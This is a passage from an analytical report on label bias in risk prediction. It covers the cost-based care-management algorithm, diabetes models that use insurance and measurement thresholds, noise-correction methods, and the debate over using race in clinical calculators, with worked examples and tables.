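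Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, puts the problem in symbols for economics students at MIT. Using this report's notation, the proxy Y′ can be right on average, with E[Y′] = E[Y], while

E[Y′ − Y | Black] < 0 and E[Y′ − Y | White] > 0.

Autor adds that this can affect a model that does not use race, if its other features predict race. The cost algorithm is an example. Its scores matched the later costs of both groups, so its other features apparently already contained most of what race could have added to a cost forecast. Leaving race out did little to protect Black patients from the error in the proxy.

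### Training on illness instead of cost

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted "avoidable" costs (those of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The table shows the results for the patients with the top 3 per cent of scores, using data held out from training.

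| Outcome used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best of the three at finding the outcome it was trained on. Training on chronic conditions instead of total costs put 41 per cent more of the conditions in the top group and nearly doubled the group's proportion of Black patients. The selected patients accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs. A health system that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by training on chronic conditions.

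The study's abstract reports a larger effect from removing the bias, with the proportion of Black patients automatically identified for the programme rising from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This comes from a simulation that replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used the number of conditions patients actually had during the year, which a real model would have to predict, so the increase from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what changing the predicted outcome could achieve.

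The hospital's doctors could have corrected the score when they decided whom to enrol, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

A different simulation kept the original score but, among patients with similar scores, selected those with the most predicted chronic conditions. The proportion of Black patients in the programme rose to 26.9 per cent, and the share of all chronic conditions found among enrolled patients rose from 3.4 per cent under random selection to 6.4 per cent. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health, regardless of cost score, gave 29.2 and 7.6 per cent respectively. So a hospital that cannot retrain a vendor's algorithm could get most of the benefit by re-ranking patients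 with similar scores by predicted health. The real gains might be smaller, because these simulations leave out administrative limits on enrolment, such as which practice a patient attends.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the features and training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some improvement was almost certain because the new index and the test both used measures of health, but the reduction is impressive for a change to the target alone.

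### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable choice of outcome in some ways. Insurance claims record it completely, sicker patients tend to cost more, and care management programmes are partly meant to save money. If a programme's only purpose were to find expensive patients, cost would be the true outcome and there would be no label bias. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost, which could not have revealed label bias.

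Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes do not reduce all kinds of costs. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs or chronic conditions would suit that purpose better.

Even a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of who will benefit from the programme. A health system wants to enrol the people who will benefit, and it assumes that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. But someone with five stable, well-treated conditions may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with two that are out of control. Measuring the benefit itself would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, which is much harder than prediction.

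Death could be used as the measure instead because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis, but it is hard to predict. Autor describes a 2016 study of Medicare patients by Einav and colleagues, in which fewer than 10 per cent of those who died within a year had a predicted risk above 50 per cent. A model that predicted death would also miss people with painful or disabling conditions that rarely kill.

### Removing past spending and demographics

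In both the original algorithm and the corrected version, the developers kept the features they had. In 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues instead removed features and kept future cost as the training outcome, using a dataset that Obermeyer's team had released.

The full model had 150 features, covering patients' current health, their past medical spending, and their age, sex and race. The reduced model had only the 128 features describing current health. The researchers ranked patients by each model's predictions and imagined enrolling the highest-ranked patients in programmes with up to 20,000 places. They counted how many of the enrolled patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

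At every programme size, the reduced model enrolled more of these high-need patients and more Black patients than the full model did. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues present these results in a graph without giving the counts.

Two patients with the same recorded conditions may have spent very different amounts last year. The one who spent more will probably spend more again, so past spending improves the forecast of cost. The higher spending could be due to a more severe form of the same disease, easier access to specialists, or something else. If severity explains most of the variation in spending among such patients, past spending is useful information about need. If access explains most of it, a cost model that uses past spending will favour people who already get plenty of care.

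The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but several features of the test make that conclusion uncertain.

To protect patients' privacy, the released dataset contains artificial values, generated to approximate the conditional distributions in the real records. Whether to keep past spending depends on how it is related to later illness among patients with the same current health. Synthetic data can easily weaken this kind of relationship, between two variables after accounting for many others. If that happened here, past spending would look less informative about illness than it is. Someone with access to the original records could check by running the same comparison on them.

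The researchers also removed all 22 features at once, so the result does not show which ones made the full model worse. Race may be one of them. Among patients with the same recorded health, being Black predicts lower costs but probably not better health later on, which is a good reason to keep race out of a model trained on cost. But the commercial algorithm never used race, so its manufacturer could not gain any part of the improvement that came from removing it. Age is less likely to have made the model worse, because older people tend both to cost more and to develop more chronic diseases. Removing age may even have made the reduced model less accurate. Adding race, age, sex and past spending back in every combination would take only 16 models, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues have published their data and code.

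The test somewhat favours the reduced model. Chronic diseases last for years, so a patient who has three of them now will probably have three next year. A model restricted to current health ranks patients mostly by their existing conditions and closely related measurements, and the test then counts their conditions again a year later. Past spending may contain information about severity that this count misses. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on total costs was much worse at finding conditions than the model trained on conditions, but very slightly better at finding avoidable costs. A test based on hospital admissions might therefore show a smaller advantage for the reduced model, or none.

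Finally, the count of chronic diseases, like the recorded strokes, depends partly on access to care. Black patients at the hospital made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have left more of their diseases undiagnosed. If so, the reduced model, which enrolled more Black patients, would have found more high-need patients than the graph shows. But people of any race who avoid doctors tend to have short records in both years, so both models would give them low scores, and the test would wrongly count those scores as correct.

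Together with the blood tests in the 2019 study, the results make it likely that a cost model with all these features directs some help away from sicker patients. They provide much less evidence on how far removing the features would help in a real programme, or whether a health system should remove all of them.

### Removing features compared with replacing the proxy

To see how the two remedies differ, suppose a health system divides its patients into four groups of 100, by number of recorded conditions and by whether their access to care is good or poor.

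| Group | Average cost next year | High-need patients next year |
|---|---|---|
| Four conditions, good access | $20,000 | 60 |
| Four conditions, poor access | $11,000 | 70 |
| Two conditions, good access | $12,000 | 20 |
| Two conditions, poor access | $6,000 | 30 |

A full model trained on cost ranks the groups by the middle column, so it puts people with two conditions and good access ahead of people with four conditions and poor access. A reduced model without access as a feature predicts $15,500 for everyone with four conditions and $9,000 for everyone with two. A full model trained on need ranks the groups by the last column.

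| Model | High-need patients in 100 places | High-need patients in 200 places |
|---|---|---|
| Full, trained on cost | 60 | 80 |
| Reduced, trained on cost | 65 | 130 |
| Full, trained on need | 70 | 130 |

With 200 places, leaving out access works as well as replacing the proxy, because both models enrol everyone with four conditions. With 100 places, the reduced model chooses at random among people with four conditions and finds 65 high-need patients on average. The model trained on need does better because it can use poor access as a sign of worse health. Leaving out access stops the cost model from ranking people with poor access too low, but it also removes this useful information about their health.

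In the care management case, replacing the proxy seems a better remedy than removing features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their models on records that included every patient's later chronic conditions, so a developer with the same records could train on those conditions directly. The model would then be trained on the outcome it is tested on, and with enough data the usual argument for using every feature would apply again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues accept this, and describe collecting data on the true outcome as the most direct solution. But they compared only models trained on cost, so their study does not show how much of the gain from a better outcome a developer could get by removing features alone.

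When no better outcome measure is available, removing features has the practical advantage of requiring no new data. For example, an insurer that has claims but no clinical results can drop past spending from its cost model.

In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) are sceptical of relying on the removal of biased features, since most data carry some bias and removing every such feature may leave nothing to predict from. They recommend building a causal model of how the data arose. For a model of health need, this would mean stating how access to care affects costs and how ethnicity affects access, even if nobody has measured access. As with the measurement model for arrests, the answer then depends on those assumptions.

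Studies in other areas of medicine give some support for replacing the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a 2021 study of unexplained racial disparities in pain, by Pierson and colleagues, among the evidence that training on the true outcome can make predictions both more accurate and more equal. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their own case that label biases are "fixable", but say that producing better labels requires a deep understanding of the field.

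A new outcome can have label bias of its own. Suppose the developer of the care management algorithm trains it on diagnosed chronic conditions and keeps the number of past outpatient visits as a feature. People who see doctors more often have more of their diseases diagnosed, so the model will give them higher scores, as in the invented example of colon screening and stroke. The bias may well be smaller than it was with cost, but the developer still has to decide whether the number of visits is a better indicator of patients' health or of their chances of being diagnosed.

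## Undiagnosed diabetes and health insurance

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey asks a sample of Americans whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes, and it also tests their blood. A researcher can therefore train one model on diagnoses and another on the disease itself, and test both on the same people. Mikhaeil and colleagues used the survey to find out whether health insurance should be included in a model trained on diagnoses, and whether a measurement model could make better use of it.

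### Diagnoses and blood tests

*Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) gives the official definitions. Diabetes is diagnosed if the person reports a diagnosis made outside pregnancy. It is undiagnosed if the person reports no such diagnosis but has a fasting blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or an HbA1c of at least 6.5 per cent. Between August 2021 and August 2023, 11.3 per cent of adults had diagnosed diabetes and 4.5 per cent had undiagnosed diabetes, so more than a quarter of adults with diabetes were undiagnosed.

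Whether a person's diabetes is diagnosed depends partly on insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues take their estimates from *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022), which used the same survey. Among people with diabetes, about 29 per cent of those without insurance had no diagnosis, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. This is probably because people without insurance see doctors less often, and a doctor usually has to order the test.

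Some of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups. Mahoney, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes*, adjusted for age, obesity, poverty, education and several other factors in survey data on 13,029 adults under 65. Private insurance was associated with 18 per cent lower odds of having undiagnosed diabetes. The estimate for Medicaid, the public programme for low-income people, was similar but not statistically significant. These odds can't be compared directly with the 29 and 16 per cent, because they depend on how many people have diabetes as well as how many cases doctors miss. The researchers also adjusted for where people usually get care, which probably removed part of the effect of insurance.

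### Adding insurance to a model trained on diagnoses

Suppose that 14 per cent of people of a certain age and weight have diabetes, whether or not they are insured, and that one in five is uninsured. The full model, which uses insurance status, learns the recorded rate of diabetes in each group, while the reduced model, without insurance status, learns the average recorded rate across both groups.

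| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of diabetes | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Recorded rate, and full model's prediction | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| Reduced model's prediction | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Full model is too low by | 2.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Reduced model is too low by | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

Both models underestimate everyone's risk. Including insurance makes the predictions slightly better for insured people and much worse for uninsured people, who were already less likely to be diagnosed. By the one-half rule, leaving insurance out is more accurate as long as the true rate among the uninsured is between about 12.6 and 16.6 per cent.

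Mikhaeil and colleagues report this pattern in the real data. Adding insurance to the model trained on diagnoses made its predictions worse when they compared predicted risk with the observed rate of diabetes, including cases found only by the blood tests. The model underestimated risk most for uninsured people. The evidence is in their calibration plots, since the overall scores in their appendix hardly differ between the full and reduced models. The last column of the table is for a model trained on the true outcome.

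| Measure | Reduced model | Full model | Measurement model | Trained on true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.324 | −0.324 |
| Brier score (higher is better) | −0.206 | −0.206 | −0.202 | −0.202 |
| "MSE" (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| All predictions that were correct (accuracy) | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
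| Negative predictions that were correct | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

The Brier score here is minus twice the mean squared error, so the mean squared error was about 0.10. Mikhaeil and colleagues also report a row labeled "MSE", which must be a different quantity, but they do not define it.

The first two columns tie, as one would expect from the invented example. In that example, adding insurance raises the mean squared error by only about 0.00005, which would disappear when rounded to three decimal places. An overall score can therefore hide an error of several percentage points in a minority of patients. A developer who looked only at this table would conclude that insurance makes no difference.

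A similar effect can occur without an explicit feature for the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a medical imaging experiment in which a random 25 per cent of one group's positive cases were relabelled as negative. The damage depended on how well a model could tell from the images which group a patient belonged to. A model that cannot tell has to learn one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in the other group offset most of the errors. Dropping insurance from the diabetes model helps for the same reason, but it would help less if income and employment remained as features and largely revealed who was insured.

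### A diagnosis threshold that depends on insurance

The measurement model of Mikhaeil and colleagues keeps insurance and uses it to describe how diagnoses go missing. It starts from a hidden severity H, which depends on the person's features and on chance:

H = m(x) + random variation.

A person has diabetes if H is at least 0. A doctor diagnoses it only if H is at least t, a threshold above zero that is higher for uninsured people. Anyone with a severity between 0 and t has undiagnosed diabetes. If the random variation has a logistic distribution, then

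Pr(diabetes) = logit⁻¹(m(x))

Pr(diagnosis) = logit⁻¹(m(x) − t).

The model is fitted to diagnoses using the second equation and predicts diabetes using the first. It is close to an ordinary logistic regression with a fixed correction for insurance.

The diagnoses alone are not enough to estimate the threshold t, because uninsured people could have fewer diagnoses through either less diabetes or a higher threshold. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore set t from the published estimates. They start from a total diabetes rate of 14 per cent, which is about −1.8 on the log-odds scale. If 16 per cent of insured people's cases are undiagnosed, their diagnosis rate is 11.8 per cent, or about −2.0. If 29 per cent of uninsured people's cases are undiagnosed, their diagnosis rate is 9.9 per cent, or about −2.2. Each group's threshold is the distance between its value and −1.8, which they put at 0.21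 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people.

If an insured person and an uninsured person each have a 10 per cent chance of a diagnosis, adding the thresholds back gives the insured person a 12.1 per cent chance of having diabetes and the uninsured person a 14.0 per cent chance. The ordinary full model would give both 10 per cent.

In the appendix table, the measurement model does about as well as the one trained on the true outcome. Its small leads on some measures are probably due to chance. About 85 per cent of the people did not have diabetes, so a model that always predicted "no" would be almost as accurate as any of these, and the measurement model's gain in accuracy over the ordinary models looks tiny. Judging by the figures, it flagged roughly 18 per cent of the people with diabetes, compared with 11 per cent for the reduced model.

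Most of this overall improvement probably has little to do with insurance. Both thresholds are above zero, so the model raises everyone's predicted risk. A simpler model with one threshold for everyone and no insurance feature might have scored nearly as well in the table, but Mikhaeil and colleagues do not report that comparison. The benefit of using insurance should appear mainly in their separate calibration plots for insured and uninsured people, where the measurement model's predictions closely matched the true rates in both groups.

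The test was also easier than it would be for most proxies, because the estimates used to set the thresholds came from the same national survey, in overlapping years, as the data used to test the model. A developer who had everyone's blood tests could train on them, so the method is more useful to someone who has only diagnoses for their own patients but can look up national rates of missed diagnosis.

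### Three definitions of undiagnosed diabetes

Those national rates depend on what counts as diabetes. A single high reading can be a fluke, so doctors normally confirm it with another test. *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* therefore uses two definitions that are stricter than the official one. "Persistent" cases have high glucose or high HbA1c after adjusting for how much the readings vary within a person, and "confirmed" cases have both. The last column below shows what each definition would imply for a person with a 10 per cent chance of a diagnosis, if doctors missed the same share of cases at every level of risk.

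| Definition (2017 to March 2020) | Share of cases undiagnosed | Implied chance of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Either test high once (age-adjusted) | 28% | 14.0% |
| Persistent | 17.8% | 12.2% |
| Confirmed | 9.5% | 11.0% |

For studying insurance, the blood-test outcome is much better than a diagnosis, because the survey offers the test to insured and uninsured people alike. But it is also imperfect, and the size of the correction depends on a choice of definition that we can't settle from the data.

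Mikhaeil and colleagues used the persistent definition to set their thresholds. If their test data counted a single high reading as diabetes, as the official figures do, the thresholds were probably too low. The model also adds a small random amount, averaging 0.08, to each person's threshold to account for habits such as avoiding doctors. They left this amount out when calculating the thresholds, so at a diabetes rate of 14 per cent, doctors in the complete model miss about 22 per cent of cases among insured people and 33 per cent among uninsured people. This may have offset the low thresholds.

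### Errors by race in diagnosis-trained scores

Factors other than insurance also influence who gets a diagnosis. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity, using data on about 18,000 people from the 2011 to 2018 surveys. For every racial and ethnic group, the model's scores were lower than the rate of diabetes found by either a diagnosis or a blood test. The gap was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people.

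Giving the model race and ethnicity did not prevent this, because the model used them to predict diagnoses. Its scores could be perfectly calibrated to diagnoses in each group and still be wrong about diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care is part of the reason, and cite evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. They did not test a model trained to predict diagnoses without using race, so this result does not show whether race should be left out.

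*Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* reports that Asian Americans were among the groups with the highest proportion of undiagnosed cases, which suggests a weakness in a measurement model whose threshold depends only on insurance. If doctors miss more cases among insured Asian patients than among insured White patients, a model with a single threshold for insured people will underestimate Asian patients' risk. A developer could add more thresholds, but would need a reliable outside estimate for each one.

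### Wrong assumptions in the arrest model

In the arrest example, the measurement model outperformed both regressions. When Mikhaeil and colleagues removed neighbourhood from it, the model became slightly less accurate and its errors became correlated with neighbourhood. Neighbourhood was therefore useful to a model that represented the effect of policing on arrests, even where it harmed a regression that treated arrests as crime. Insurance is likewise useful to a model that represents its effect on diagnoses, even where it harms a regression that treats diagnoses as diabetes.

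This benefit depends on values that the arrest records cannot supply. With ample data, the best prediction of future behaviour is

βZ + w(A₀ − kZ), where k = α + βγ and w = γδ / (1 − k²).

The term in brackets is the part of a person's arrest record that is unusual for their neighbourhood. We can determine k and the product γ²δ from the records, but not β or γ. The value we assume for β directly enters the prediction as a difference between neighbourhoods. The unusual part of the arrest record is uncorrelated with neighbourhood, and the value we assume for γ changes only its weight, w.

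The table shows what happens when the true β is 0.2 and the other strengths are 0.4. The last column is the average overprediction for people in an area where policing is one standard deviation above average.

| Model | Error on behaviour | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement model, correct values | 0.927 | 0 |
| Measurement model without neighbourhood | 0.934 | −0.08 |
| Measurement model, γ assumed to be 0.8 | 0.935 | 0 |
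| Measurement model, β assumed to be 0.4 | 0.967 | +0.20 |
| Measurement model, β assumed to be 0 | 0.967 | −0.20 |
| Reduced model | 0.936 | −0.06 |
| Full model | 1.017 | +0.28 |

Doubling γ removes nearly all of the measurement model's advantage over the reduced model. Doubling β is much worse and creates a large error by neighbourhood. If the assumed β is wrong by more than about 0.1 in either direction, the ordinary reduced model, which leaves neighbourhood out, is more accurate than the measurement model. The measurement model is still better than the full model until β is wrong by about 0.3.

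These figures agree with Mikhaeil and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, in which they multiplied the correct β and γ by a range of factors. They recommend a sensitivity analysis whenever outside knowledge is weak. To find which values need it, an analyst can rewrite the model to separate the quantities fixed by the data from the rest, as in the formula above. When that is too hard, the analyst can change the priors and see which estimates move. Wide priors also carry the uncertainty through to the predictions.

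Mikhaeil and colleagues did not publish a similar analysis of the diabetes thresholds, though the three definitions give some idea of the range. It is fairly narrow because national blood tests exist. No equivalent survey exists for crime, and an error of 0.1 in β would be easy to make. A measurement model for diabetes is therefore much more trustworthy than one for reoffending.

### Reweighting and noise-corrected training

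Other methods correct the training data or the way the model learns from it, for example by giving some training cases more weight. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proves that training on biased outcomes with suitable weights is equivalent to training on the true outcomes, except that it changes how common each kind of case is. The proof assumes that the bias multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential factor of a particular form, and the analyst still has to find its strength.

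For diabetes, weighting the diagnosed cases is nearly equivalent to using the threshold model. Counting each diagnosed person 1.23 times if insured and 1.46 times if uninsured multiplies the odds of diabetes by those amounts, which is the same as adding 0.21 or 0.38 to the log-odds. Setting the weights therefore requires the same outside estimates as setting the thresholds.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) chooses weights that make the share of positive cases equal in both groups, which avoids the need for outside estimates. It proves that this can recover the best classifier under a model in which some of one group's positive cases are labelled negative. But equalising the shares makes sense only if the true rates are equal. Uninsured Americans tend to be younger, so their overall rate of diabetes may well be lower, and these weights would then overstate their risk.

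Noise-corrected training uses the error rates directly. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), a model predicts the true outcome, and a table of error rates converts that prediction into one for the recorded outcome, which training compares with the actual record. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) changes how prediction error is measured, so that the average error calculated from recorded outcomes equals the average error on the true outcome. It can estimate unknown error rates, but only under further assumptions.

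Many of these methods assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true outcome. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that in practice it often depends on features of the case as well, as it does here on insurance. In the invented example, doctors miss 18.6 per cent of all cases. Correcting everyone's risk by that one rate gives 14.4 per cent for insured people and 12.2 per cent for uninsured people. The predictions are closer to the true 14 per cent, but the false gap between the groups grows from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

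In experiments with medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) similarly found that methods based on a table of error rates performed much worse when the errors depended on the image than when they were random. A developer can use separate tables for insured and uninsured people, but then has to know the error rates for both groups.

### Estimating missed diagnoses from testing records

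Two newer approaches get some of the missing information from records of who was tested. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) estimates risk for untested patients by combining the known prevalence of a disease with assumptions about doctors' decisions. For example, an analyst might assume that among patients with the same cancer risk, height does not affect who gets tested.

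*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for diseases that get steadily worse, which uses no outside estimate of prevalence. If doctors test one group less often, they tend to find the disease in that group at a later stage, so the stage at diagnosis contains information about earlier missed cases.

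The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of unseen states through the signs each state produces. The states are no disease, early disease and late disease, and the signs are test results or the absence of a test. The model estimates how fast the disease progresses and how often doctors test each group. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group. An ordinary prediction model is trained on these estimated diagnoses.

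In a simulation, doctors tested people with early disease half as often if they belonged to an underserved group. The table shows the ratio of actual to predicted cases in that group. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

| Simulated conditions | All features | Group membership left out | Reconstructed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions correct | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
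| Tests miss 5% to 10% of cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

Leaving out group membership barely helped. The simulated group had a higher risk of disease and was also tested less, so removing membership probably replaced one underestimate with another of about the same size. The reconstruction worked better because it kept the difference in risk and removed only the difference in testing.

The model was less reliable when its assumptions failed. Imperfect tests led it to estimate that 65 per cent of early cases progressed in each period, when the true figure was 10 per cent, though it still predicted better than the alternatives. When the disease progressed faster in the underserved group, the ratio was 0.90, so the model overestimated that group's risk.

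Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 people from UK Biobank, a large health study. Diabetes had by far the strongest association with testing, with about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months. Among people without diabetes, the ordinary model's ratio was 1.55, and training on reconstructed outcomes reduced it to 1.01.

That improvement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the hidden Markov model reconstructed the "actual" cases in the ratio. The ratio of 1.01 shows that the prediction model learned the reconstruction, which could still be wrong. Earlier studies provide some support, as they fit the estimates that disease takes four years to progress from early to late and that only about half of cases were diagnosed.

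The kidney data also provide little evidence about leaving features out. The comparison model left out ethnicity, sex and deprivation but kept diabetes, the feature most closely tied to testing, and its ratio stayed at 1.55. Diabetes also raises the risk of kidney disease, so leaving it out could have made the predictions worse. Testing a random sample of people for kidney disease, as the national survey does for diabetes, would show whether the reconstruction is right and whether any feature should be left out.

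## Race as a feature in medical risk models

For decades, American doctors entered a patient's race into the calculators they used to estimate kidney function or the risk of heart disease. Since 2020, medical societies have replaced several of these calculators with versions that leave race out. Supporters and opponents of the change make both moral arguments and claims about accuracy. The claims about accuracy depend partly on whether medical records capture illness equally well in every racial group.

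### The argument for using race

In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski argues for keeping race in risk models. He assumes that a doctor's only aim is the best result for each patient. The doctor should then group patients by every observed characteristic that helps predict illness and give each group the care that works best for it on average. Leaving out race merges groups whose best care may differ, so Manski concludes that it harms patients of all races.

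Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) model this in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*. A doctor must choose treatment A or B without knowing whether the patient is ill (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The doctor knows p(x), the probability of illness among patients with the same routine features x, and p(x, z), the probability among those who also share the patient's race z. The doctor also knows the average benefit of each treatment to ill and healthy patients, and picks the treatment with the higher expected benefit.

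By Good's theorem, with treatments as the acts, a doctor who relies on p(x, z) does at least as well on average as one who relies on p(x). Manski and colleagues add a formula for the size of the gain. If A is the better choice for the group as a whole but B is better for patients of some races, then using race gains

(share of patients for whom B is better) × (their average benefit from getting B instead of A).

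A more accurate prediction that changes nobody's treatment is therefore worth nothing in this model.

Critics object that race is a social category and that nobody has shown it to cause the illnesses these models predict. Manski replies that neither point matters for prediction. For example, a doctor can use a family history of breast cancer to predict risk without separating the effects of shared genes from those of shared surroundings.

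Manski answers the objection that using race perpetuates inequality by arguing that it is fair to give each patient the best available care. He and his colleagues extend the model to an earlier period, when society can spend money on preventing illness. Discrimination and poverty may leave some patients at higher risk, but the doctor's best decision still depends on patients' current risks.

All of this requires the probabilities to be correct. Manski and colleagues state that Y must measure health accurately and not be a proxy like the one in the care management algorithm. If p(x, z) is instead the probability of a recorded illness, the proof no longer shows that using race is better for patients.

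### When missed cases reverse the answer

Suppose doctors prescribe a drug whenever the risk of a disease exceeds 7.5 per cent, the level above which the drug does more good than harm. Among patients of the same age with the same test results, a fifth belong to a minority group. The records show the disease in 8 per cent of the majority and 6 per cent of the minority. The reduced model, without race, estimates a risk of 7.6 per cent for all these patients, so they all get the drug. The full model, with race, estimates 8 per cent for the majority and 6 per cent for the minority, so only the majority get it.

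Let the benefit of treating one person who would have become ill be 1, and the burden of treating anyone be 0.075. If the records are complete, withholding the drug gives a net gain of 0.2 × (0.075 − 0.06) = 0.003 per patient, or 30 per 10,000. But if doctors missed 40 per cent of the minority's cases, the group's true risk is 10 per cent, and withholding the drug gives a net loss of 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.075) = 0.005 per patient, or 50 per 10,000. The full model does more harm than good once doctors miss over a fifth of the minority's cases.

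If the minority instead has the higher recorded risk, and doctors also miss more of its cases, the true gap between the groups is wider than the recorded one. Using race then moves the predictions in the right direction, though not far enough, and by the one-half rule it should stay in the model. So missed cases are a reason to leave race out mainly when the group with more missed cases has the lower recorded risk.

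Manski discusses biased proxies and quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide by Obermeyer and others. The *Playbook* advises developers to worry about the outcome a model predicts, not its features. According to the guide, a model trained on a biased proxy "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables". That is true, but the features affect how large the bias is, as neighbourhood did in the arrest model.

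### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated how much patients gain from using race in three risk models that American guidelines recommended. They applied the heart disease and breast cancer models to national survey data, and the lung cancer model to data from a screening trial with about 54,000 participants. To predict risk without race, they calculated each person's risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn. They then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of the people whose other features were the same.

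The predictions without race were badly calibrated. They underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. But leaving race out changed few decisions. The last two columns of the table use the same units as the example above.

| Disease and decision | Risk threshold | Same decision with or without race | Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | Benefit of the model without race over treating or screening nobody, per 10,000 |
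|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: statins | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Breast cancer: preventive drugs | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Lung cancer: CT scan | 2.0% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that a moderate error doesn't change the decision. Those whose decision does change are close to the threshold, where the benefits and drawbacks of treatment are nearly equal. Even in the racial group that gained most, the gain was at most 17 per 10,000.

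Including race in a model is more useful when treatment is rationed, because patients just below the cut-off may then have much to gain from treatment. If only people with a heart disease risk above 12 per cent could have statins, a model without race would gain Black patients about 533 per 10,000, and adding race would gain them about 80 more.

Coots and colleagues assume that the models with race are accurate and use them as the standard for comparison, so these calculations cannot show that including race does harm. They acknowledge that label bias could make a model with race worse than one without it.

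For heart disease, missed cases probably would not change the answer. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) reviewed seven medical algorithms in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and noted that the heart model did not count heart failure, which is more common among Black people. The outcome therefore left out part of the risk for Black people, whose predicted risk was already higher. The researchers also reported that the model overestimated risk in every racial group, which makes it a doubtful standard for deciding who should get statins.

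It is less clear whether including race makes breast cancer predictions more accurate. Black women in the United States have a lower recorded rate of breast cancer than White women, but their death rate from it is 40 per cent higher. Late diagnosis, worse treatment or more aggressive tumours could explain the difference in deaths. If some of the lower recorded rate comes from cancers that doctors missed, a model that includes race will underestimate the risk for some Black women. Asian women gained most from including race in the breast cancer calculations, because it lowers their predicted risk. If fewer of their cancers are recorded because they have fewer mammograms, some of that gain is not real.

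This problem is much smaller in a diabetes example from the review by Coots and colleagues, because the outcome includes the national survey's blood tests. Without race, the model underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Adding race corrected this, but 94 per cent of people would have received the same screening advice either way, and the total benefit rose by only 0.2 per cent. So the large improvement in calibration and the small improvement in decisions do not seem to depend on a biased outcome.

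### The return of colorectal cancer after surgery

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) fitted models with and without race to predict whether colorectal cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor high-risk patients more closely. They used records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for the cancer between 2008 and 2013 in Kaiser Permanente's Southern California health system.

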